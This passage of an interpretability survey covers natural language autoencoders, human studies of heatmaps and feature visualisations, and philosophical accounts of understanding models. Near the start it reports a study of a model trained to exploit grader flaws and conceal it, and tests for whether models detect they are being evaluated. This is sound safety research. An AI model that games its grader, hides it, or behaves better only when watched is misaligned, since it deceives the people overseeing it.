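Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had performed checks of this kind. Šekrst and Geld reply that the interventions, not the reconstruction score, supported the explanations. They also think the interventions support less than the researchers concluded. The reward experiment shows that something in the activation affects the choice of number, but it could be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer. That is fair, although the Dallas experiment is also somewhat ambiguous, since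 a label such as "Texan places" would have predicted the same answers as "Texas".

The objection matters most where an independent check is hard to find. An important use of the method is detecting whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, since it might then behave better than usual. On 10 of 16 tests, the verbaliser's texts indicated such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those the model's own output never mentioned it. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Steering the model with a direction for "this is a test" raised the rate, and steering the other way lowered it. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would respond to these changes in the same way.

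One experiment avoids part of this difficulty because the correct answer was known in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. AI agents then had to find the cause of the model's strange habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes succeeded without seeing any of the training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not help. The result shows that the method is useful for investigations, but it is weaker evidence that the text describes the activations, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model and so had already learned about the invented study.

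In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) designed further tests with known answers, using Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. (Mossing also worked on the original method.) In one test, the model had to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It was nearly always more accurate when it read the verbaliser's texts instead of the original document, so the texts brought out information that the model did not give when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone, so this advantage may not extend to stronger models.

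A harder test was whether the verbaliser's text could be used to identify the cause of a model's mistake. Qwen3-8B answered 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. The researchers removed the misleading mark and asked again to find out whether it had caused the model's mistake. They then had a language model try to determine this from the verbaliser's text. Its performance did not improve after early training or with any of the researchers' changes to the method. Šekrst and Geld say the reconstruction score cannot support causal claims of this kind. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's results on two other models point to a different explanation. In a similar task, a linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had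 caused the answer, but the verbaliser's texts never mentioned the hint.

Longer training did not solve the problem. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose at first, but the texts later became worse at revealing the period of a book and the technique behind an answer to a maths problem, while the reconstructions kept improving. A better reconstruction therefore does not always mean a more useful text.

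Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false statements by adding a short final stage of training, in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded accurate claims and penalised inaccurate ones. When they applied this reward from the start, the texts became vague instead. The reward covers only claims that Opus can check against the passage and its likely continuations. Claims about the model's inner state are neither rewarded nor penalised, so this stage does not train the verbaliser to get them right.

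## Do explanations help people understand a model?

Deletion tests and benchmarks with known answers compare an explanation with the model without involving people. To find out what people learn from an explanation, researchers give them a task with a right answer, such as predicting which photograph will activate a unit or what a classifier will output. A second group must do the same task without the explanation, because people can often do fairly well just by looking at the input.

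### Generated images against photographs

Feature visualisation had been in use for about a decade before anyone measured whether it helps people predict the activation of a unit inside a network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants nine images that strongly activate a channel in GoogLeNet and nine that barely activate it. Participants then saw two new photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low activation, and had to pick the one with the high activation.

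Ten participants were right 82% of the time with images generated by the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, and close to 50% of the time without any examples, so the generated images helped. But ordinary ImageNet photographs, which the researchers included as a simple baseline, raised accuracy to 92%, and participants reached correct answers almost four seconds faster with them. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew convolutional networks well did no better than those who didn't. Opinions of the generated images varied widely, and a few participants found them exhausting to interpret.

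The two test images were themselves photographs, so the comparison may seem to favour photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on real images.

Another supposed advantage of generated images is that they isolate the cause of an activation, while a photograph also contains whatever tends to accompany that cause. To test this, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel and hid one square in each. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

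The 323 crowdworkers each worked with one kind of example. Accuracy was 67% with generated images and between 66% and 67% with photographs, with a mixture of the two, or with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. People who saw no examples still scored 60%. They could do this because the hidden square matters more when it covers the main object, and always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. In this test, generated images were no better than photographs at helping people identify causes, though a finer test might show more because a fixed square can't cover exactly the part that matters.

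### Nine networks and a harder test

GoogLeNet was already an old network by 2023, when Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine image models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They gave the task with two photographs to more than 1,900 people. The largest model had 89 million learned numbers, against 6.8 million for GoogLeNet, and some models had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. They thought that larger models might be easier to read unit by unit, because a layer with more units needs less superposition. But with photographs as examples, people scored roughly 80% for all the models, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Photographs were more helpful than generated images for every model.

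Even the 80% depends on an easy test, because the two test photographs came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. The researchers repeated the experiment on two of the models with slightly less extreme test photographs, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the example images were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were generated. Participants had learned little beyond what the strongest cases looked like, as expected from the theorem by Geirhos and colleagues on how little a function's peak reveals about the rest of it.

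### Right answers by elimination

People can also do well on this task without knowing what a unit responds to. Suppose the images that barely activate a unit all show corn, and one of the two test photographs shows corn. People can then choose the other photograph by elimination.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters. They kept the images that barely activate a unit but replaced the ones that strongly activate it with images from the middle of the activation ranking (25,000th out of 50,000). These images reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to, so accuracy should have been 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants).

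The two models have different baselines, so their raw scores are not comparable. The 2023 study ranked ResNet-50 above the transformer, 83% to 80%. But ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its baseline, while the transformer scored between 26 and 27 points above its own, which reverses the order. Subtracting the baseline is only a rough correction, since knowing what a unit ignores is part of knowing how it behaves. Still, the earlier rankings of models with similar scores are now hard to trust.

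Comparing two kinds of example for the same network is safer. In one version of their experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed participants only a single strongly activating image, so they could not answer by elimination. Participants were still correct more often with a photograph (73%) than with a generated image (64%).

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

For their main experiment, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks with no wrong option to rule out. They compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of data and serve many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text. All are about the same size except ViT-S, which is smaller.

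The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in each model's final layer. For each of 559 photographs, they tested the three features that mattered most to the model's classification. Participants studied a generated image of the feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where it was active in each photograph. They then either clicked where in a new photograph they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After quality checks, the analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

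Some features cover most of an image, and a careless click on one of those is more likely to land somewhere active. The scoring corrects for this. Let $p$ be the share of pixels that the clicked pixel equals or exceeds on the new photograph's heatmap, and let $m$ be the same share for a pixel of average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2m} & \text{if } p < m \\[2ex] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{p - m}{2(1 - m)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

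A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1. If 80% of the pixels are below average and the clicked pixel has a higher value than 90% of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.1/0.4 = 0.75.

The researchers measured the written descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity that CLIP computes between a description and the relevant parts of the feature's photographs. Unrelated pairs average 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The click scores below are multiplied by 100.

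| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on both tasks. People were worst at locating DINOv2's features and agreed least about them, but described them with the most confidence. Other researchers had been treating DINOv2 as an example of a model with readable features, perhaps because its features seem clear.

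The best predictor of a model's scores was how small an area its features typically cover, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the click scores and 0.82 with agreement. The first correlation may be partly due to the click scores and the measure of area both coming from heatmaps, but the agreement scores don't use heatmaps. A feature that is active on one small part of an object gives people something more definite to name than a diffuse feature does. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did better than DINOv2 on every measure except confidence.

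Colin and colleagues also conclude that a model's readability is unrelated to its capability, since they found no significant correlation between readability and performance on three standard tasks. Their data don't establish this, because the study could easily have missed a real trade-off. With only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 in either direction to count as significant. On two of the tasks, classifying images and dividing them into labelled regions, all the correlations were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77.

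### Predicting what a model will answer

Most people who need an explanation care about a model's decisions, not its individual features. The relevant test for them is simulatability, which is whether they can predict those decisions. But explanations often reveal the decision being predicted. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability. A fair test therefore shows people explanations for some inputs and asks them to predict the model's decisions on others.

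Colin, Fel and colleagues ran such a test with 1,150 people in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). Participants studied images with a classifier's answers, and some groups also saw heatmaps. All participants then predicted the classifier's answers for new images, without heatmaps. They never saw the correct labels, so they could learn only the classifier's own rule. A control group received fake explanations that marked whatever tends to catch the eye and did not depend on the classifier.

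The first of the three classifiers was meant to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves in a way that non-experts find very difficult. The third worked on ImageNet photographs, half of which it had misclassified. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over three sessions.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
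|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Fake heatmap | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Heatmaps clearly helped people understand the wolf classifier, and they also helped with the leaves. The wolf classifier's rule depended on the snow, a separate part of the picture, so even a coarse patch over it was enough to reveal the rule. On the ImageNet photographs, no method was of real use, and Grad-CAM, the best method for the wolves, had the lowest accuracy. When a classifier confuses two objects, the heatmap may cover the right object without showing what the network detected there. None of the usual automatic measures of faithfulness predicted which heatmaps would help. Measures of how complicated a heatmap looks, or how hard it is to tell what it highlights, were better at predicting failures.

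The wolf experiment also shows that people can use heatmaps to find a shortcut nobody has warned them about, at least when it occupies its own part of the image. Other shortcuts are harder to find. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial images in which the researchers knew which attributes biased the model. Concept-based explanations did not help people identify those attributes, and neither did examples of how an image would have to change to alter the model's answer.

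Hase and Bansal (2020) had asked similar questions in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, using film reviews and a table of personal records for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. They tested 32 students, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 responses. Half of the tests used forward simulation. Students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's answers for new cases, then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The other half used counterfactual simulation, in which students saw a case and the model's answer and predicted whether an edited version would get the same answer. The researchers balanced the cases so that students who guessed the true answer would match the model only half of the time.

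The researchers tested LIME, prototypes, two other methods and a combination of all four. LIME improved predictions on the personal records by 11 percentage points, and prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by about 10. No other improvement, including the combination's, was statistically significant. The two significant results deserve some caution because the researchers made 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one result this strong. With so few students, the researchers could also have missed a modest benefit from the other methods.

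One failure shows why an accurate explanation may not help. The model rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", the model rated it as negative. Anchor, one of the methods, looks for words that are enough to keep the answer the same, and here it gave only "bittersweet". That may well have been right, but it gave students no information about reviews without the word. LIME listed five words, including the three that changed, but gave them all tiny weights, so its explanation didn't suggest that changing them would reverse the answer. Only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were correct.

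Earlier experiments also had mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), which is mainly about how to design such studies, cites an experiment in which heatmaps did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about pictures.

### Judging whether a model is right

A doctor or a content moderator usually has to decide whether to accept a model's answer, and rarely has to predict it. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether explanations help with this decision, using 320 people and the image classifier ResNet-34. Each participant saw an image, the classifier's answer and its confidence score, and judged whether the answer was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training photographs from the class the classifier had chosen. One group's heatmaps came from a separate program that marks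 the most prominent object in an image without using the classifier.

The classifier got about a third of the images right and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The rest were adversarial examples. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements. Extremal perturbation is a heatmap method that searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score.

| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
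| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people were no more accurate with Grad-CAM than with the heatmaps that ignored the classifier, and neither improved on the confidence score alone, but the similar photographs did. On dog breeds, no aid improved on the confidence score, and two made people significantly less accurate. Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six with similar photographs were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for the five with Grad-CAM. These groups are tiny, but unfamiliarity with heatmaps doesn't seem to explain why Grad-CAM didn't help the other participants.

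The researchers then left out the adversarial images and weighted the others to match how often the classifier is right in practice. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepted answers above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People with only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. So people working with the classifier did better than the classifier alone, and heatmaps seemed to help. But on dog images, people with heatmaps did worse than the threshold rule, while those with similar photographs did slightly better.

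### When people accept too much

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people with explanations generally accepted more of the classifier's answers, and they cite an earlier study of text classifiers by Bansal and colleagues that found the same whether or not the answers were right. This is over-reliance, and it can look like an improvement. Suppose that a model is right in a share $q$ of cases, and that an explanation makes people accept an extra share $d$ of its answers, with no regard to which ones are right. They gain $qd$ correct judgements and lose $(1-q)d$, so their accuracy changes by

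$$qd - (1-q)d = (2q - 1)\,d$$

If the model is right 80% of the time and people accept 10% more of its answers, they become 6 percentage points more accurate without getting better at recognising its mistakes. If the model is right only a third of the time, the same change makes them about 3 points less accurate. This could explain why similar photographs helped with dog breeds when most of the classifier's answers were right, but hurt when two thirds were wrong.

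Researchers have to look separately at right and wrong predictions to detect over-reliance. *HIVE* (2021) tested Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet and two other methods with nearly 1,000 people. The explanations led participants to trust the model's predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and did not enable participants to tell right predictions from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the experiments were unfair to prototype networks. They hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, so participants could not follow the network's steps. The paper also calls the detailed rating scales unreliable. These criticisms of the prototype results are reasonable, but they don't affect the finding for Grad-CAM.

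A more recent experiment found an even wider gap between confidence and accuracy. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked 455 people to judge from heatmaps whether an image classifier was right. More than half described their experience with explainable AI as intermediate or advanced. Their judgements were correct 51.4% of the time, while their average confidence was 73%. They favoured one of the two answers, giving it in about 70% of the cases where it was correct and 67% of the cases where it was not. The experiment shows that people can be fairly confident in judgements from heatmaps that are barely better than guesses, but it can't show whether the heatmaps caused the overconfidence, because nobody did the task without them.

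### Why confidence, prediction and catching errors come apart

Confidence seems to depend a good deal on how easy an explanation is to take in. Labarta and colleagues displayed the heatmaps in three colour schemes. Participants with impaired vision were as accurate as the others in all three, but they felt less confident and found the task harder, and the difference in confidence was larger with a scheme designed for colour-blind people. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For film reviews, they estimated that one extra point on the seven-point scale changes accuracy by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. High ratings like those volunteers gave FaCT's concepts are therefore weak evidence that people could predict what the model would do.

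Making explanations easier to read is still worthwhile. For *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people about pictures explaining a classifier of facial expressions. Most found a heatmap on its own unhelpful because it showed no recognisable part of the face. Their alternative is a line drawing that emphasises cues such as a raised eyebrow or a wrinkled nose. In a test with 176 people, those who saw a drawing for a thirtieth of a second identified the expression better than those who saw the photograph. But the test did not measure whether people could predict the classifier's answer for another face. The program also adjusts its lines partly to match the classifier's answer, so a drawing could make a wrong answer look right.

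People need a general rule to predict a model's output on new inputs, but most explanations describe only one input. They could turn the heatmaps of wolves into a rule because the background mattered every time. The word "bittersweet" explained the output for one review but didn't suggest a rule for predicting the output for other reviews.

Catching a model's errors requires knowledge of the subject as well as of the model. The participants who studied leaves learned to predict the classifier's answer about 85% of the time, but nobody had told them the correct species, so they could have predicted a wrong answer without knowing it was wrong. The same lack of knowledge probably explains the results for dogs, since a heatmap over a dog's body is little help to someone who can't tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter.

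People can also catch errors without understanding anything about the model. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The heatmap covered the bird, as it would have if the label had been right. The three training photographs showed real lorikeets, which have a distinctive blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Anyone could see from the photographs that the label was wrong, but they learned only what lorikeets look like, not why the classifier made the mistake.

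## What does it take for a person to understand a model?

In most experiments on explanations, a person's correct predictions count as evidence that they understand the model. Philosophers of science disagree about whether that is enough. Some think a person must know how the model's parts produce its behaviour, while others would accept a simplified, partly false account if it is useful. There is also disagreement about whether trained networks still need explaining.

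### Explained but not understood

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that deep networks can already be explained, in the same sense as anything else in science. They start from a classic account by the philosopher Carl Hempel, in which an explanation is a valid argument with true premises, at least one of them a law. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet near the ball.

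Erasmus and colleagues' main example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. When a hospital used it, it agreed with experts on 90% of images. To explain one of its classifications, someone would list every weight and connection, the pixel values, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. The classification then follows by arithmetic. They apply three other accounts of explanation, two of them based on causes and mechanisms, and find that the classification can be explained under each, since extra premises or parts make an explanation longer but don't stop it from being one.

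*Visualising and Explaining Deep Learning Models, and the Idea of Artificial Understanding* argues that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is really one between accuracy and understanding. Understanding requires both an explanation and something that depends on the person, such as background knowledge. An engineer may follow an explanation that means nothing to a radiologist.

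They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. One way is to cover fewer cases. If a network has learned to output $|x|$, the size of a number without its sign, then for positive inputs the simpler formula $x$ is enough. Another way is to replace the network's function $f$ with a simpler function $g$ that keeps the difference

$$\int \big(f(x) - g(x)\big)^2\, dx$$

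small. A decision tree can approximate a network as closely as anyone likes, but the closer it gets, the larger it tends to become. Even a perfect match doesn't guarantee understanding, just as someone who understands an English sentence may not understand its translation.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez rejects the claim that networks already have scientific explanations. Páez points out that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a list of weights describes one particular network. The list also doesn't relate the pixels to the answer in a way anyone can use. These are good reasons to doubt that Hempel's account fits. Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, since many sets of weights would predict equally well. That doesn't follow, because engineers who have the trained network can read the weights it uses, even though the training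 data may be compatible with many other sets. The full list is true and available, but it gives most people no understanding, as Erasmus and colleagues would agree.

### Known mechanism, unknown algorithm

A more radical position is that neural networks were never very mysterious. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) criticise what they call mysterianism about known mechanism. Mysterianism is the idea that the human mind cannot be understood, and they consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to extend it to machines that people have designed and built. Engineers know a network's structure, its purpose, and the function they want it to approximate. They can't always predict what it will do, but the same is true of pendulums and databases. Guest and colleagues think that people who say nobody understands these systems aren't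 using "understand" in any technical sense, and that such talk helps to sell AI.

The usual reply is that knowing a system's purpose and construction doesn't tell you its algorithm. Someone could know that a program is meant to win at chess, and know how every chip in the computer works, without knowing whether the program looks three moves ahead or relies on memorised positions. This matters because an opponent who knew it looked only three moves ahead could set a trap that takes four. In ordinary software a programmer chooses the algorithm, but in a neural network it comes from training. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as grown instead of built, and says researchers typically don't know how their models perform a given task.

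The structure of the digit network, for example, was completely known, but the guess that its first layer would detect edges was wrong.

Guest and colleagues are right that unpredictability alone doesn't show a lack of understanding. A physicist may be unable to predict where a double pendulum will be in a minute, but she can explain that this is because tiny differences in how it starts grow quickly. Nobody could give a comparable explanation of why the digit network labelled an image of noise as a 5. Guest and colleagues are also right to object to treating this ignorance as a sign of something mind-like in the machine, since an unknown algorithm could turn out to be very simple.

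### How the parts produce the whole

If the learned algorithm is what people don't know about a model, then perhaps understanding the model means finding that algorithm. Kästner and Crook (2024) take roughly this position in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They distinguish the architecture that programmers specify, such as the number of layers and the training procedure, from the structure that emerges in training. They argue that to understand a model, people need to know how the parts of this learned structure work together to produce the model's behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes mechanistic explanation similarly, as identifying a mechanism's parts, their causal interactions and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon being explained.

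Kästner and Crook criticise most explainable AI for its "divide-and-conquer" approach of picking a separate method for each situation. They illustrate the problem with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that CLIP could classify an object such as an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A heatmap would highlight the label but wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it and not the apple. Researchers examined the model's units and found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to written words for it. Knowing this, an engineer could predict that other labels would cause similar errors.

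The main example is the work of Olah and colleagues on the units that detect curves in GoogLeNet. The researchers generated images for the units in the first five layers and sorted these units into families. They then followed the weights backwards from the curve detectors to the pixels. The curve detectors responded to curves in photographs, and the researchers used artificial curves in different colours, both filled and unfilled, to rule out that they were responding only to a few familiar objects. Finally, one of the researchers built an imitation by setting the weights by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but its algorithm can be described in a few sentences. Simple filters feed detectors of rough lines, which feed detectors of lines and early curves, and these feed the curve detectors.

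Lillicrap and Kording hoped for a language in which a programmer could write a powerful network without training it. The curve circuit comes close to this, though only for one small part of one network.

Kästner and Crook answer several objections. Models such as GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, are too large for anyone to inspect weight by weight, but researchers don't have to, because patterns often recur. People may lack words for what a network has learned, but scientists regularly invent new concepts. Biologists still don't understand the brain, but a network is easier to study, because researchers can read every weight and repeat any experiment exactly. Kästner and Crook accept that the work is expensive and may not be worthwhile when little is at stake.

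Their answers make the project look reasonable, but they don't show that anyone has understood a large model as a whole. An attribution graph, for example, explains a model's response to only one prompt. If understanding required knowing the complete mechanism, nobody would understand any leading model. Kästner and Crook avoid this conclusion by allowing that a fairly abstract description is sometimes enough, which raises the question of what it has to be enough for.

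### Being able to use what you know

Páez defines understanding by what a person can do. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student has learned that carbon dioxide causes global warming. She can answer an exam question, but she doesn't understand why the planet is warming until she can connect the cause with the effect, which requires a climate model that includes the greenhouse effect. Páez also draws on Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who say that someone who understands a thing can tell "what would have happened if things had been different". Being able to repair a system, improve it or exploit its weaknesses also counts as understanding it.

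On this view, researchers can test understanding without guessing what is in a person's head. The standard for understanding also varies with context. De Regt notes that in the seventeenth century people generally thought mechanics was intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact. After Newton, action at a distance became the model of intelligibility. Similarly, a parole officer and a computer scientist may both understand a risk model even though they can do different things with it.

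For machine learning, Páez recommends surrogate models, which are simple models trained to imitate a complicated one. If the surrogate is a decision tree, a user can follow the branches that a case did not take and see what would have led to a different answer. A heatmap shows which parts of an input mattered but not why. People have difficulty predicting new outputs from heatmaps, and Páez takes this as a sign that they haven't understood the model. However, a readable set of rules can fail the same test. In an experiment he cites, rules helped people identify the decisive factor in a system's advice but did not help them predict its advice in new situations.

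Páez's earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, adds a further requirement. It distinguishes knowing what something is for from knowing how it works. An alarm clock rings because its owner set it to wake her, and also because a circuit connected the buzzer to the battery. He thinks that people who know only which inputs go with which decisions have given up on explaining the model, and have no good reason to expect the pattern to continue when the data change. This brings him closer to Kästner and Crook than his emphasis on use suggests. It also creates a difficulty for surrogate models, because these learn by matching the network's inputs with its outputs.

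### Two rules for one network

An example shows how much this difficulty matters. Suppose a lender's network, with thousands of weights, has learned to refuse people who have missed several payments unless their income is high. It does not use age, but most of the past applicants who missed payments were under 30. An auditor who knows none of this fits two simple rules to the network's decisions. The age rule refuses everyone under 30, and the payment rule refuses everyone who has missed several payments. The table covers 100 past applicants.

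| Applicants | Number | Network | Age rule | Payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, missed payments, ordinary income | 28 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Under 30, no missed payments | 2 | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| 30 or over, no missed payments | 60 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 30 or over, missed payments, high income | 8 | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| 30 or over, missed payments, ordinary income | 2 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |

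The age rule agrees with the network on 96 applicants and the payment rule on 92, so an auditor who looked only at agreement would choose the age rule. But suppose one of the 28 young applicants asks whether she would have got the loan if she had paid on time. The age rule implies that she would not, and the payment rule correctly implies that she would. The age rule could also fail badly with new customers. Suppose 100 new applicants are all over 30. Forty have ordinary incomes and have missed payments, and the other 60 have missed none. The age rule agrees with the network on only 60 of these applicants, while the payment rule agrees on all 100.

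Neither rule describes the calculation that the network performs, so neither would satisfy Kästner and Crook. Erasmus and colleagues could count both as interpretations by approximation, with the age rule closer on the past data. They say that their framework needs a separate theory of which features of an explanation produce understanding, and this case shows why. The payment rule does better on Páez's test because it gives better answers about what would have happened otherwise. But which rule is better depends on the use, and someone who wanted only the total number of refusals would do better with the age rule, which gives the correct figure of 30 rather than the payment rule's 38.

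### Useful falsehoods

Rudin objects to surrogates because an explanation that differs from the model must be wrong somewhere. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls a broader version of this the rationalisation objection. On this view, a surrogate offers a rationalisation instead of real understanding because it computes something different from the original model and sometimes gives different answers. He quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the apparent benefit "fool's gold".

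Fleisher accepts that surrogates differ from the original in both ways, but denies that this prevents understanding. Scientists constantly use idealisations, which the talk abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* defines as aspects of a scientific model that deliberately misrepresent something to make it easier to understand. Students learn why objects fall from Newton's mechanics, which is strictly speaking false. In Páez's example, an engineer who uses the same theory to find out why a bridge collapsed surely understands the collapse. He also points to underground railway maps, which distort distances but must show the right stations and connections. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, observes that science has not traditionally required strict fidelity to the truth, and sets out to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

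The two lending rules show why that separation is necessary. According to Fleisher, a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation containing information about causal patterns and can use that information. A causal pattern is a regular relationship in which changing one thing changes another while everything else is held fixed. The payment rule contains such a pattern, since changing an applicant's payment record often changes the network's decision. The age rule does not, because changing only the applicant's age never changes the decision. So the payment rule gives some real understanding of the network's decisions and the age rule gives none, even though the age rule is more accurate.

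This also matters for how people build surrogates. Fleisher's main example, LIME, runs the network on altered inputs. Altering the ages of the lender's applicants would show that the decisions stayed the same. A surrogate fitted only to past decisions is built without this check.

Some philosophers think that falsehoods are merely convenient and never contribute to understanding. On this view, the payment rule helps because missed payments do count against an applicant, and leaving out income just makes the rule shorter. The disagreement makes little difference to which rule to use, since both sides would keep the payment rule and reject the age rule. But it does matter which part of a rule is false. The payment rule would mislead an applicant with a high income, because it omits the factor that decides her case.

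Rudin's worry still applies to people who can't test the explanation they receive. An auditor with access to the network can change one input and see whether the decision changes, but a rejected applicant who is given one plausible rule can't tell whether it resembles the age rule or the payment rule.

### Understanding the world through a model

Scientists often want to understand what a model makes predictions about, such as a disease or a protein, much more than the model itself. Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that they can do this without knowing much about how the model works inside. In her view, the main obstacle is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty. For a network that recognises skin cancer, doctors already have a great deal of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to disease.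 She contrasts this with a network meant to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, where such evidence is lacking.

The pneumonia records support her emphasis on the link. A doctor could completely understand the readable model's asthma curve and still draw the wrong conclusion about asthma. The doctor would also need to know how hospitals had treated those patients, and could not learn that by studying the model more closely.

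In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that Sullivan's claim depends on what she means by understanding. In a weak sense, people can gain some understanding from a network they don't understand, but this is a modest claim. They argue that if understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain it, our poor understanding of deep networks limits what we can learn with them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly says that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding.

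The two positions are easier to reconcile if how much a scientist needs to know about the model depends on her question. Suppose a network predicts the shape of a protein, and laboratory tests confirm it. A biologist can use the shape to explain why a drug binds to the protein. She needs good evidence that the shape is right, but she doesn't need to know the network's weights. But the prediction doesn't explain why the protein folds into that shape. The network may have learned something that would explain this, such as a regularity no biologist has noticed, but to get it from the network she would have to work out what the network had learned.

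Accurate deep networks don't have to stay hard to understand. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner see no fundamental trade-off between predicting the brain and understanding it. Some neuroscientists worry that modelling the brain with deep networks only exchanges one black box for another. Crook and Kästner agree that the networks are difficult to understand, but consider this worry unfounded.

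## What would it mean for a model to understand something?

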